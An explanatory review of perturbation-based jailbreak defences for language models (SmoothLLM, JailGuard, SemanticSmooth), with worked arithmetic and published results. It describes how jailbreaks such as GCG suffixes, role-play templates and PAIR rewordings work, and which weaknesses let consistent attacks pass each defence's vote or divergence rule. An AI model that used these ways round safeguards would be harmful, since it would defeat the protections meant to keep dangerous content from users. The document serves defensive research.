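# Can jailbreak defences that look for inconsistent answers withstand attacks built to be consistent?

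## Why would changing a few words expose a jailbreak?

A perturbation-based defence is a safeguard for a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It makes several slightly altered copies of a prompt, passes each one to the model, and compares the answers. If the answers differ sharply, the defence treats the prompt as an attempt to misuse the model. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes these defences as tests of whether a model behaves consistently when the same input reaches it in several forms. They use extra computing time, since a defence that makes eight copies has to call the model eight times.

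### Safety training, refusals and jailbreaks

Developers train language models on text from across the internet, which often includes hate speech and malware (Robey, Wong and colleagues, *SmoothLLM*, 2023). A model that has only learned to continue such text may reproduce it on request. Developers therefore add safety training, a later stage in which the model learns to answer harmful requests with a refusal, typically an apology and a short explanation. According to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), vendors of commercial models usually rely on this training or on a separate moderation system.

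A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to give a harmful answer it would normally refuse. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) classes this as a failure of invariance, because changing the prompt's surface form makes the model less likely to refuse even though the harmful intent stays the same. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, similarly observe that many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal and reorganise the information that expresses it. A jailbreak therefore depends on the target model (the model being protected) being sensitive to wording. A perturbation-based defence tries to use that sensitivity against the attacker.

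Jailbreaks differ from prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions, often in a document or web page that the model reads, to override what the application's developer or user asked for. The planted instructions need not be harmful in themselves.

To say whether a jailbreak worked, somebody or something must decide whether the answer is harmful. This is the judge, which may be a person, a second language model, or a list of key phrases. Robey and colleagues write the judge as a function JB that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. For n harmful requests, with R₁ to Rₙ as the target model's answers to the corresponding attack prompts, the attack success rate is the average

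ASR = (1/n) × [JB(R₁) + … + JB(Rₙ)].

An attack that obtains harmful answers to 40 of 100 requests has an attack success rate of 40%.

Judges make mistakes, and perturbing a prompt can cause them. Robey and colleagues found that heavy edits sometimes confused the target model, which then replied that the question made no sense. A keyword judge counted this as a successful jailbreak because the reply contained no stock refusal phrases. A yes-or-no verdict also cannot record partial compliance, so Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) use a scale from 0 to 10 in *AlcaTRAz*. To check their automated judge, they had five people rate 1,104 answers. The raters' agreement was 0.511, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

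### Three ways of making a jailbreak

Some attackers state the harmful request plainly and use software to search for a suffix, a string of characters that makes the model comply when placed after the request. The best-known method is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), from 2023, and its suffixes mostly look like gibberish. Robey and colleagues estimate that GCG uses about 256,000 queries by default to find one suffix. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and fluent prose scores far lower.

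In a long role-play template, a person writes a scenario, often with a fictional character who is supposedly exempt from the usual rules, and leaves a place for the request. The text is coherent, and other people can reuse it with their own requests.

Some jailbreaks reword a harmful request in ordinary language, without gibberish or a fixed template. The attacker may rephrase the request, present it as a hypothetical, or spread it over several turns of conversation. A second language model often does the rewording. In PAIR, a method from 2023, this model revises its prompts in response to the target model's answers.

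Researchers disagree on how to classify jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues use "semantic jailbreak" for any fluent prompt that can't be disarmed by removing a short stretch of text, including role-play and rewording. Yet they group PAIR with GCG as an automated token-level attack (tokens are the word fragments that a model processes), whereas Robey and colleagues call PAIR a semantic attack. A claim that a defence stops "semantic" jailbreaks may therefore be based on prompts that other researchers would classify differently. Some attacks, such as requests hidden in ciphers or computer code, fit none of the three descriptions well. Yin and colleagues put these in the same family as PAIR.

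### Perturbations, variants and answers

A perturbation is a small change to a prompt. It may replace, insert or delete characters, mask a word, substitute a synonym, or rewrite the whole prompt by paraphrasing it or translating it into another language and back. Each perturbed copy of a prompt is a variant, and N is the number of variants the defence makes. Suppose a user asks, "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?", and N is 3.

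| Perturbation | Variant | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced characters | How lomg should I boil an egg for a sofr yolk? | About six minutes, then cool it under the tap. |
| Masked word | How long should I ____ an egg for a soft yolk? | Boil it for six minutes or so. |
| Paraphrase | What boiling time gives a runny yolk? | Roughly six minutes for a medium egg. |

The three answers differ in wording but agree in substance. No judge would find any of them harmful, and a well-tuned defence lets the prompt through. If the prompt had been a jailbreak, the same kinds of change might have produced one harmful answer and two refusals, which is the disagreement that the defence looks for.

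A false positive is a benign prompt that the defence treats as an attack. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua et al., 2025) gives a real example from a model that accepts images. A user wanted help reading the distorted text of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to screen out automated visitors. The picture was blurry, so the model guessed at the letters and read them differently each time. The defence treated the disagreement as a sign of a jailbreak.

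False alarms matter because most users are not attackers. Yin and colleagues' defence checks whether a request survives being broken down and reconstructed. They report false positive rates of 2.2% and 1.6% on two sets of benign requests, which are low for this literature. But if one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak, a 2% rate would still produce about twenty false alarms for every real attack.

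### The instability assumption

The defence can only work if the same changes affect jailbreaks and benign prompts differently. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) states this most directly, claiming that attack inputs are inherently less robust than benign ones, whatever the method of attack. This instability assumption combines three claims.

- The harmful answer disappears when someone perturbs the jailbreak.
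- The answers to a jailbreak's variants disagree with one another.
- Benign prompts do neither: their useful answers survive perturbation, and the answers to their variants agree.

One of these claims can be true without the other, though they are easily confused. Suppose a jailbreak has eight variants. If the model refuses all eight, the harmful answer has disappeared but the answers agree, so a defence that looks only for disagreement would not flag the jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues added a separate rule for this case. If four variants draw the harmful answer and four draw refusals, the answers are split as evenly as possible, but the jailbreak still works half the time. If all eight draw the same harmful answer, the answers are as consistent as those to the question about the egg.

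Some defences rewrite the prompt once, so they have no answers to compare. They work if the rewriting prevents harmful answers but preserves useful ones. The survey *JailbreakZoo* (2024) traces this approach to early work that paraphrased a prompt, or split its words into different tokens, to disrupt an attack. A recent example, Reš and colleagues' AlcaTRAz, inserts punctuation at positions that an automated search selected in advance. Across 33 openly available models and 22 types of attack, the most common harm score fell from 10 to 2, while the average score for answers to benign questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. This is fairly good evidence that many existing jailbreaks are fragile, though some answers remained highly harmful.

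The claim about benign prompts holds only approximately. When Robey and colleagues used twenty variants of each prompt and changed 5% of the characters, the accuracy of Llama 2, a model from 2023, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% on a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. Models can still answer ordinary questions when the text is slightly damaged, but heavier damage makes them less accurate, which limits how much a defence can alter a prompt.

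Zhang and colleagues attribute jailbreaks' greater fragility compared with other prompts to how attackers make them. An attack prompt usually comes from a carefully built template or an extensive search, and its effect depends on details that the template or search happened to settle on, so changing one may break the attack. An ordinary question doesn't depend on such details, because the model answers its meaning, which a typo leaves mostly intact.

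The explanation fits searched suffixes best. GCG scores a suffix by how likely it makes the desired answer, without checking whether the suffix still works after edits. Robey and colleagues tested the effect of edits on Vicuna, an open chatbot. The unedited suffixes succeeded on 98% of requests, but on fewer than 1% after some kinds of random change to a tenth of their characters.

The argument is weaker for role-play templates. A few wrong letters probably do little to disrupt a long scenario, since the rest of the text repeats its point, but a paraphrase or a round of translation can rewrite the instructions it relies on.

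The explanation is less convincing for reworded requests. Pratap and colleagues argue that such a prompt has no fragile part to break, because its meaning makes it harmful. If so, a paraphrase that preserves the meaning would preserve the attack, and a perturbation strong enough to destroy the meaning would also ruin benign prompts. But a reworded request might get past the model's safety training only narrowly, in which case a slightly different wording could make the model refuse. We would need to measure how often that happens.

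### From images to prompts, and to attackers who choose

The idea comes from randomized smoothing, a defence for image classifiers that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common label. It is attractive because it comes with a proof that no change to the picture below a certain size can alter the label. Robey and colleagues applied the design to prompts, but their guarantee holds only for attacks that are already fragile.

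A suffix is k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever k or more of its characters change and works whenever fewer do. Real prompts seldom have such an exact threshold, so *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this condition with a probabilistic one. Either way, the guarantee depends on a property of an attack that the attacker chooses.

Much of the evidence that jailbreaks are unstable comes from attackers who had no reason to make them stable. Reš and colleagues distinguish an attacker who does not know about the defence, one who knows that some defence is present, and one who knows its exact rule and can optimise against it. Their experiments cover only the first, as do those of Pratap and colleagues, who took their jailbreaks from public sources. Both used a fixed attack set, a collection of jailbreaks made without regard to the defence under test.

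A jailbreak does not have to be fragile. When Hua and colleagues re-tested JailGuard, they found prompts that kept drawing harmful answers when perturbed, although nobody had selected them for that property. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against the whole defended system, could deliberately keep only consistent attacks, those whose variants all or mostly still draw the harmful answer.

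## How do these defences turn unstable answers into a decision?

Once they have answers to N variants of a prompt, some defences apply a vote rule, which counts the harmful answers and follows the majority. Others apply a divergence rule, which measures how much the answers differ and flags the prompt if they differ too much. Both rules work against a jailbreak that fails under most perturbations. They give different results for a jailbreak that fails only occasionally, and neither stops one that works under every perturbation.

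### SmoothLLM: a majority vote

SmoothLLM, the defence that Robey and colleagues published in 2023, changes q percent of a prompt's characters in one of three ways. Whoever runs the defence chooses q. SmoothLLM draws the new characters at random from an alphabet of 100 letters, digits, punctuation marks and other symbols.

- **Insert** picks q% of the characters at random and adds a new character after each.
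- **Swap** picks q% of the characters at random and replaces each with a new one. (Despite the name, no two characters trade places.)
- **Patch** picks a run of consecutive characters, q% of the total, and replaces the whole run.

The question about the egg has 46 characters, so q = 10% changes four of them.

| Perturbation | One possible variant |
|---|---|
| Insert | Howk long shoul%d I boil an e7gg for a soft yoTlk? |
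| Swap | How lo#g should I bMil an egg fur a sof9 yolk? |
| Patch | How long should I x%4R an egg for a soft yolk? |

Patches did less harm to ordinary use than swaps, probably because a patch ruins only one or two words while swaps damage words throughout the prompt. On everyday physical reasoning, for example, Llama 2 scored 70.3% with patches and 64.3% with swaps at the same settings.

The defence perturbs the whole prompt because it has no information about whether there is an attack string or where it starts, so some of the changes miss the string. In Robey and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, the average GCG prompt had 168 characters, about 95 of them in the attack suffix. With q = 10%, a swap changes 16 characters, of which nine on average fall in the suffix. A single variant might leave the important part of the suffix intact, so the defence makes several.

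The full procedure has five steps.

1. Make N variants of the prompt, perturbing each one independently.
2. Get the target model's answer to each variant, R₁ to R_N.
3. Have the judge mark each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't.
4. Set V = 1 if (1/N) × [JB(R₁) + … + JB(R_N)] > γ, and V = 0 otherwise.
5. Pick at random one of the answers whose mark equals V, and return it to the user.

V is 1 only if the share of harmful answers exceeds the margin γ (gamma), which is usually 1/2. With ten variants, at least six answers must be harmful, so a tie favours the defender. If seven answers are refusals and three are harmful, the user receives one of the refusals.

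SmoothLLM shows the user an answer to a damaged copy of the prompt, never to the prompt as typed. It does not block anything. If eight of the ten answers are harmful, it returns one of those eight.

The rule that lets a defence judge most of the answers harmful and still return one comes from image classification, where the majority label is the best guess at the right one. The rule makes more sense given the judge used in the GCG experiments, which was a list of refusal phrases. Any answer without such a phrase received a 1, and so would a good answer about boiling an egg. A defence that blocked every prompt with V = 1 would therefore turn away nearly all its users. In effect, the vote measures whether the model usually refuses, and the defence treats a prompt that the model usually answers as acceptable.

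SmoothLLM thus depends on the harmful answer disappearing in at least half the perturbed variants. It also needs useful answers to benign prompts to survive perturbation. The answers don't have to agree in content, so ten different but sensible replies to a request for a poem would cause no trouble.

Robey and colleagues also designed a variant to spare benign users the damage from perturbation. It raises the margin to (N − 1)/N, so V is 1 only if every answer is marked 1. According to the paper, when V is 0 the defence returns the model's answer to the original prompt.

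Read literally, this rule would undo the defence. Suppose a jailbreak produces nine refusals and one harmful answer. V is 0, so the defence would go back to the intact jailbreak and return the model's answer to it, which is harmful. An appendix repeats the rule in the same form, but a defence that returned the answer to the original attack prompt could not have achieved the results reported beside it. PAIR's success rate fell from 82% of requests against undefended Vicuna to 43% against the tilted variant, and GCG's fell from 58% to 0%.

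The most likely explanation is that the paper swapped the two cases. Suppose the judge marks every unrefused answer 1, and the defence returns the original prompt's answer when V is 1 and a refusal when V is 0. Benign prompts would then receive undamaged answers, because the model rarely refuses their variants. This matches Robey and colleagues' finding that this version of the defence performed as well as the undefended model on a test of following instructions. This is a reconstruction, so it needs checking against working code before the tilted vote is used. If it is right, a single refusal among the N answers stops an attack, but if the model refuses none of the variants, the defence returns its answer to the attacker's original prompt.

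### JailGuard: measuring disagreement

Zhang and colleagues designed JailGuard to detect prompt injections as well as jailbreaks, which helps explain why it uses a different rule. In one of their examples, an injected instruction makes a spam filter answer "Not spam" about a lottery scam. The answer contains neither harmful content nor a refusal, so SmoothLLM's judge would have nothing useful to count. But if a perturbation breaks the injected instruction, the answer changes, and a defence can measure that change without knowing what the attacker wanted.

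JailGuard creates its variants with mutators, procedures that each apply one kind of perturbation. Eight of them work on text.

- Four act on characters at random. They delete characters, insert punctuation, or write the word "Mask" in square brackets into the text or over part of it.
- One replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary.
- One translates the prompt into a randomly chosen language and back again.
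- Two targeted mutators write the same mask into or over the text, but concentrate on the sentences that contain the prompt's most frequent words.

The targeted mutators are designed to counter role-play templates, which tend to repeat a persona's name and instructions many times. They change each character with a probability of 2.5% in the three sentences with the highest word-frequency scores, and 0.5% in the other sentences.

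By default, JailGuard makes eight variants and randomly chooses a mutator for each, with a probability of 52% for targeted insertion and 24% each for punctuation insertion and back-translation. Zhang and colleagues used 70% of their dataset to optimise these probabilities and set the detection threshold. They reported their main results on the whole dataset, so the published accuracy partly reflects prompts used to fit the settings.

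With the answers collected, JailGuard compares them as follows.

1. **Turn each answer into a vector.** A standard language-processing library supplies a list of numbers for each word, and JailGuard averages these lists over the whole answer. The result, V_i for answer i, reflects which words the answer contains but not their order.
2. **Compare every pair of answers.** The cosine similarity S_ij = (V_i · V_j) / (‖V_i‖ ‖V_j‖) is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The similarities form a table with N rows and N columns.
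3. **Rescale each row.** Dividing the entries in row i by their sum gives Q_i, a set of shares that add up to 1. It describes how answer i relates to all the answers, itself included.
4. **Compare every pair of rows.** JailGuard uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_ij = Σ Q_i(k) × ln[Q_i(k)/Q_j(k)], where the sum runs over all N answers. It is 0 when two rows are identical and grows as they differ. The result depends on which row comes first, so JailGuard calculates it both ways.
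5. **Apply the threshold.** If any D_ij is at least 0.02, JailGuard flags the prompt as an attack.

JailGuard makes one exception, for jailbreaks that fail in every variant. If all the answers contain a refusal phrase, it flags the prompt regardless of how much the answers diverge.

This exception depends on a list of phrases, so it can miss a refusal. Suppose the model refuses all eight variants, but one refusal politely changes the subject and uses none of the listed phrases. If the eight answers are similar enough, neither rule applies and the prompt passes. JailGuard runs before the system's normal call to the model, so the model would next receive the original jailbreak, the one version likely to work. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often this happens, and it may be rare.

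### A worked example with four answers

Suppose N is 4 and a jailbreak draws three harmful answers and one refusal. The harmful answers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.5 to the refusal.

| | Harmful 1 | Harmful 2 | Harmful 3 | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Harmful 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Harmful 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

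The first row adds up to 3.4. Dividing by that sum gives the shares 0.294, 0.279, 0.279 and 0.147. The refusal's row adds up to 2.5 and gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Taking the refusal's row first, the divergence between the two is

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.294) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.279) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.147) ≈ 0.19.

The divergence in the other direction is 0.15. Both values are far above the threshold of 0.02, so JailGuard flags the prompt. The divergence between any two of the harmful answers is less than 0.001, but one value above the threshold is enough to flag the prompt.

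Now suppose that the fourth answer is harmful too, again with a similarity of 0.95 to the others. Every row contains one 1 and three entries of 0.95, which add up to 3.85. The shares are 0.260 for the answer itself and 0.247 for each of the others. Two rows differ only in the position of the larger share, and the divergence between them is

(0.260 − 0.247) × ln(1/0.95) ≈ 0.0007.

This is about a thirtieth of the threshold, so the prompt passes.

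The same arithmetic covers the other possible splits, if refusals also have a similarity of 0.95 to one another.

| Answers | Largest divergence | JailGuard | SmoothLLM (γ = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 refusals | 0.0007 | Flags (refusal rule) | Returns a refusal |
| 1 harmful, 3 refusals | 0.19 | Flags | Returns a refusal |
| 2 harmful, 2 refusals | 0.22 | Flags | Returns a refusal |
| 3 harmful, 1 refusal | 0.19 | Flags | Returns a harmful answer |
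| 4 harmful | 0.0007 | Passes | Returns a harmful answer |

The rules give different results when most, but not all, of the answers are harmful. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, SmoothLLM made eight variants of a role-play jailbreak and the model refused only one, so the majority vote let the attack through. With the similarities assumed above, the largest divergence among seven harmful answers and one refusal is 0.12, still six times the threshold.

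The last row of the table matters most for an attacker who can choose among prompts. JailGuard doesn't check whether the answers are harmful, so no threshold can separate unanimous harmful answers from unanimous harmless ones. Four matching sets of dangerous instructions produce the same numbers as four matching replies about an egg, and JailGuard lets both through.

Making more variants doesn't close this gap if the new answers are also harmful and similar. When every pair of answers has the same similarity s, the divergence is

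(1 − s) × ln(1/s) / [1 + (N − 1)s],

which gets smaller as N grows. Extra variants help only by giving the jailbreak more chances to fail.

The harmful answers must also resemble each other. With four variants, the formula reaches 0.02 when s falls to about 0.76. If one harmful answer were a numbered list and another a short story, JailGuard might flag the prompt because their vocabulary differs. An attacker therefore needs similar harmful answers to get past a divergence rule, but only needs enough harmful answers to get past a vote.

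JailGuard can also miss a refusal. If the similarity between the refusal and the three harmful answers is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the largest divergence drops from 0.19 to 0.017, and JailGuard lets the prompt through. A long refusal that repeats the terms of the request could plausibly score this high, because JailGuard compares average vocabulary rather than meaning. How often this happens depends on how the model writes its refusals.

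Unanimous answers do occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the attacks JailGuard missed were less severe requests near the boundary of what the model would refuse. In one case, a question about smuggling, presented as a request for help with a story, passed JailGuard, SmoothLLM and a defence that adds safety reminders to the model's instructions. The model treated the question like any other request, so there was no instability to detect.

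JailGuard relies mainly on the answers to a jailbreak's variants being different, with the refusal rule as a backup for jailbreaks that fail every time. It relies much less than SmoothLLM on harmful answers disappearing, since one sufficiently different refusal is enough. However, it also needs the answers to benign prompts to be similar, and they often aren't. Zhang and colleagues found that a request for group chat names produced very different suggestions each time, which led to a false positive. When asked which pole Antarctica is near, the model gave correct answers in such different words that the divergence reached 0.11, almost as high as in the example of one refusal among eight answers.

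The Antarctica case came from running JailGuard with more variants. The rule depends on the single largest divergence, so every additional answer is another chance to find an outlier. Counting both directions, eight answers give 56 pairwise comparisons and 32 give 992. In a smaller test, raising the number of variants from 2 to 32 increased the share of attacks that JailGuard caught from 66% to 100%. But overall accuracy for most mutators peaked between 6 and 14 variants and then fell, because benign prompts also began to exceed the threshold.

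### Rewriting the prompt instead of damaging it

Random characters make any prompt harder to understand, including those from ordinary users. To avoid this, *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) keeps the vote but replaces the character edits with rewriting. Its defence, SemanticSmooth, has the target model rewrite the prompt in one of seven ways: correct the spelling, put the verbs in the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate it into French, summarise it, paraphrase it, or lay it out with headings and lists. The model's output varies between attempts, so the same instruction can produce several variants.

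These transformations are meant to preserve meaning but do so only roughly. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a film review in English and in lower case. The past-tense version starts with "Wrote a detailed review", which is no longer a request, and the summary omits the instruction to use English.

The best transformation depends on the prompt. Correcting spelling can remove much of a gibberish suffix but does nothing to a fluent PAIR prompt. A summary might remove the fictional setting that makes a PAIR prompt work, leaving a plain harmful request that the model will refuse. However, the summary in the paper's illustration keeps the fiction.

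Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network, which they call a policy, to choose among the seven transformations. It reads the prompt and assigns each transformation a probability. During training, the policy gained a point when the model refused a transformed jailbreak or answered a benign prompt correctly, and lost a point otherwise. To save time, the researchers scored single transformations rather than the final vote. The training data were 50 prompts each from GCG, PAIR and a set of benign instructions.

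Once the policy has chosen the transformations, SemanticSmooth works much like SmoothLLM. The model answers each rewritten prompt, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judges whether each answer is a refusal, and the defence returns a random answer from the majority. If the model complies with most versions of a harmful request, the user receives one of those answers.

SemanticSmooth therefore depends on the same two conditions as SmoothLLM. Harmful answers must disappear in enough of the variants, and useful ones must survive. The answers don't have to disagree with one another. But the first condition is harder to meet with reworded requests, since a faithful paraphrase may preserve the attack along with the meaning.

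The policy may also help in a way that has little to do with instability. Ji and colleagues found that it mostly chose to summarise or reformat jailbreaks and to change the spelling or tense of benign prompts. It had therefore learned to tell the two apart before the model answered. It made similar choices for AutoDAN, an attack absent from its training data that automatically refines handwritten jailbreaks, so it had learned more than how its two training attacks look. An attacker could still try to write a jailbreak that the policy mistakes for a benign prompt and therefore changes only lightly.

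*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain and colleagues, 2023) proposed the simplest defence of this kind, which makes only one variant of the prompt and takes no vote. As Ji and colleagues describe it, a second language model paraphrases the prompt and the target model answers the paraphrase. The defence has no rule for deciding whether the prompt was an attack. If the paraphrase stops the jailbreak from working, the target model's safety training should make it refuse. Otherwise, the user receives the harmful answer.

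A defence that rewrites the prompt once works only if the harmful answer disappears in that single variant and useful answers survive. A jailbreak that survives half of all paraphrases would get through half the time, and the attacker could submit it again. Retrying can also beat a vote across several variants if the outcome changes between attempts, but a jailbreak that fails on most variants is less likely to get past a vote than a single rewrite.

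### What the defences cost

All four defences make extra calls to a language model for every user, because they need those calls to find out which prompts are attacks. The table lists the number of calls for one prompt, using eight variants for each defence that makes several.

| Defence | Rewriting | Answering | Judging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Single paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
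| SmoothLLM, judge is a phrase list | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| SmoothLLM, judge is a language model | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| JailGuard | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| SemanticSmooth | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

JailGuard needs its ninth call, which answers the original prompt, only if the prompt passes. The total excludes back-translation, which about two of JailGuard's eight variants require. SemanticSmooth could save some calls by asking for several rewritings at once.

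A system can process the variants together, so checking eight of them need not take eight times as long. Robey and colleagues measured about 3.7 seconds per prompt for Vicuna with two swapped variants and 4.2 seconds with ten. Zhang and colleagues estimated that JailGuard would take one to two seconds with eight variants in a single batch. But every variant still adds computation. Zhang and colleagues put JailGuard's usage at 3,600 to 4,000 tokens per prompt, or roughly one US cent at GPT-3.5's prices, which would come to $10,000 a day for a service with a million prompts a day. Memory use also rises. With a model that accepts images, eight variants needed about 25% more memory than the model alone.

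Zhang and colleagues suggest four to six variants when resources are limited, but Robey and colleagues point out that even two can be worthwhile. With swaps and q = 10%, this one extra call reduced GCG's success rate against Llama 2 from 52% to about 3%.

Robey and colleagues also argue that the defence takes far less computation than the attack. On the same hardware, GCG needed between 90 minutes and two hours to find a suffix, more than a thousand times as long as SmoothLLM took to process the resulting prompt. The comparison is fair if the attacker must search anew for each request. It is less reassuring when people can reuse a jailbreak, because the attacker searches only once while the defender makes extra model calls for every incoming prompt.

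## Are jailbreak prompts really unstable?

Only some jailbreak prompts are unstable. Random edits usually stop searched suffixes from working, but they stop role-play templates only if the edits are heavy enough. Many reworded requests still work in most of their variants, and mildly harmful requests that the model answers willingly have never fitted the instability assumption. Benign prompts are also less stable than a perturbation-based defence needs them to be.

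The evidence comes from fixed attack sets, so the defences had a fairly easy test.

### Searched suffixes

Robey and colleagues ran GCG on every request in AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, and then changed between 5% and 20% of the characters in the resulting suffixes. The target models were Vicuna and Llama 2, both from 2023. The unchanged suffixes succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about 51% of requests to Llama 2. Nearly every level of perturbation cut the success rate by at least half.

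The best-known result is that changing 10% of the characters brought the success rate below 1%. Robey and colleagues attribute this to insertions and patches in their main text, but to swaps in the chart's caption. The caption is more likely to be right, because elsewhere in the paper patches were the least effective of the three changes, while swaps brought the success rate below 1% on both models once the defence used more than six variants.

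According to an appendix, the researchers made the chart by running SmoothLLM with 2 to 10 variants, so its values are success rates after a vote. They are easy to misread as the chance that a suffix survives one round of edits. The per-variant success probability, p, is the chance that a random variant of a given attack prompt still draws a harmful answer. For these suffixes, p must have averaged well above 1%.

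A second experiment, with only two variants, allows a rough estimate of the average of p. When N is 2, SmoothLLM returns a harmful answer only if both variants draw one, which happens with probability p². The measured success rate is therefore the average of p² across all the suffixes. The average of p is at least this rate, because p² is never larger than p, and at most the square root of the rate, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares.

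| Target model | Change to 10% of characters | Success rate with two variants | Implied average p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Insert | 19.1% | 19–44% |
| Vicuna | Swap | 13.9% | 14–37% |
| Vicuna | Patch | 39.8% | 40–63% |
| Llama 2 | Insert | 2.8% | 3–17% |
| Llama 2 | Swap | 3.1% | 3–18% |
| Llama 2 | Patch | 11.0% | 11–33% |

On Vicuna, then, a variant with swapped characters still worked between 14% and 37% of the time, down from 98% but far above 1%. The true values may be lower, since the judge checked only for refusal phrases and counted some confused replies as successes. The estimate also assumes that the two variants succeed or fail independently.

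Suffixes still fit the first part of the assumption. The harmful answer usually disappears when the prompt is altered, and a vote across several variants catches most of the exceptions. Robey and colleagues found the same for two later suffix attacks, RandomSearch and AmpleGCG, whose success rates fell almost to zero. Those results slightly overstate the defence's success, because the researchers tried several combinations of settings for each model and plotted the best. But in a separate test with fixed settings (ten variants and 5% of characters changed), GCG also succeeded at most 1% of the time on all four models.

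Suffixes also often fail on models other than the one they were made for. Robey and colleagues made suffixes for Vicuna that succeeded on 28.7% of requests to GPT-3.5, but only 5.6% to GPT-4 and 1.6% to Claude 2. They also found that suffixes did not transfer between Vicuna and Llama 2 in either direction. This supports the view that the search exploits incidental details of one model, so small edits can easily disrupt the attack.

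### Reworded requests

The fixed-settings test also included PAIR's reworded requests. The table gives the attack success rates with and without SmoothLLM.

| Target model | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, SmoothLLM | GCG, no defence | GCG, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 47% | 58% | 1% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 12% | 34% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 25% | 1% | 0% |

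On Vicuna and GPT-4, SmoothLLM removed only about half of PAIR's successful jailbreaks. The rest beat its majority vote, which means that at least six of each prompt's ten edited variants drew harmful answers, although PAIR had not searched for prompts with that property.

GPT-3.5 appears to be an exception, but its result is weak evidence about fluent rewordings because PAIR writes new prompts for each target model, and those it found for GPT-3.5 were apparently less natural. Robey and colleagues also tested a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model rates as improbable. On its own, this filter reduced PAIR's success from 76% to 15% on GPT-3.5, but only from 82% to 81% on Vicuna and from 50% to 43% on GPT-4. SmoothLLM may have broken the GPT-3.5 prompts for the same reason that it breaks suffixes.

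An even simpler defence is to delete every word that isn't in a dictionary. This reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 58% to 10% but had no effect on PAIR's on any of the four models, presumably because PAIR's prompts consist almost entirely of real words.

Typos may be the wrong test for a fluent request, since they rarely change its meaning. A paraphrase changes much more of the wording. The best available evidence on paraphrases comes from the JailGuard experiments.

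### What JailGuard's dataset can show

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset of 11,000 items, 1,000 of which combine text with images. The rest are text only, with 6,000 benign prompts, 2,000 prompt injections and 2,000 jailbreaks. The jailbreaks come from seven methods, including PAIR, a related method called TAP, and a set of more than 50 handwritten templates. None of the seven searches for a gibberish suffix, so the dataset leaves out the attacks that best fit the instability assumption.

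The researchers kept only jailbreaks that had worked on GPT-3.5. An automated judge had to give the answer the maximum harm score of 5, and two of the researchers then checked the result by hand. Their agreement score was 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. This makes the labels unusually reliable for this literature. However, a prompt that works only some of the time can pass such a check by luck and fail later with the same wording. Some of the instability that JailGuard detects may therefore come from the randomness of the model's answers, not from the perturbations.

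JailGuard classified 86.14% of the text prompts correctly and caught 86.10% of the attacks. The best version of SmoothLLM classified 74.33% correctly and caught only 44.98% of the attacks. This comparison exaggerates JailGuard's advantage against jailbreaks because half of the attacks were prompt injections, which seldom lead to a refusal that SmoothLLM could count.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each of 4,000 attack prompts once, 2,000 of them jailbreaks, and counted an attack as stopped if the answer contained a refusal phrase. Paraphrasing stopped 1,314 attacks (32.85%). Even if all of those were jailbreaks, the other 686 jailbreaks, about a third of the 2,000, still received an answer without a refusal phrase. The number is higher if paraphrasing also stopped some of the injections. Such answers are not always harmful, but this result is hard to reconcile with the claim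 that attacks are inherently fragile.

When the researchers also applied a vote to JailGuard's own variants, it caught 41.80% of the attacks, less than half as many as the divergence rule caught with the same variants. By the same reasoning, at least 16% of the jailbreaks avoided a refusal in the vote. Many of the attacks that JailGuard catches therefore still work when perturbed, and are caught because at least one answer differs from the rest.

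This also limits what we can infer about stability from a high detection rate. If a jailbreak works on 80% of its variants, it has an 83% chance of failing on at least one of eight, which may be enough for JailGuard to flag it. A defence can therefore reliably detect a jailbreak prompt that is quite stable.

### Role-play templates

JailGuard's character-level edits worked worst against long jailbreak templates. Of all its ways of altering a prompt, inserting punctuation at random was the least effective against handwritten templates and against GPTFuzz, a tool that automatically generates variations on them. Zhang and colleagues explain that scattered edits leave the overall meaning of a long text intact. Translating the prompt into another language and back worked much better, catching 90.31% of the template attacks.

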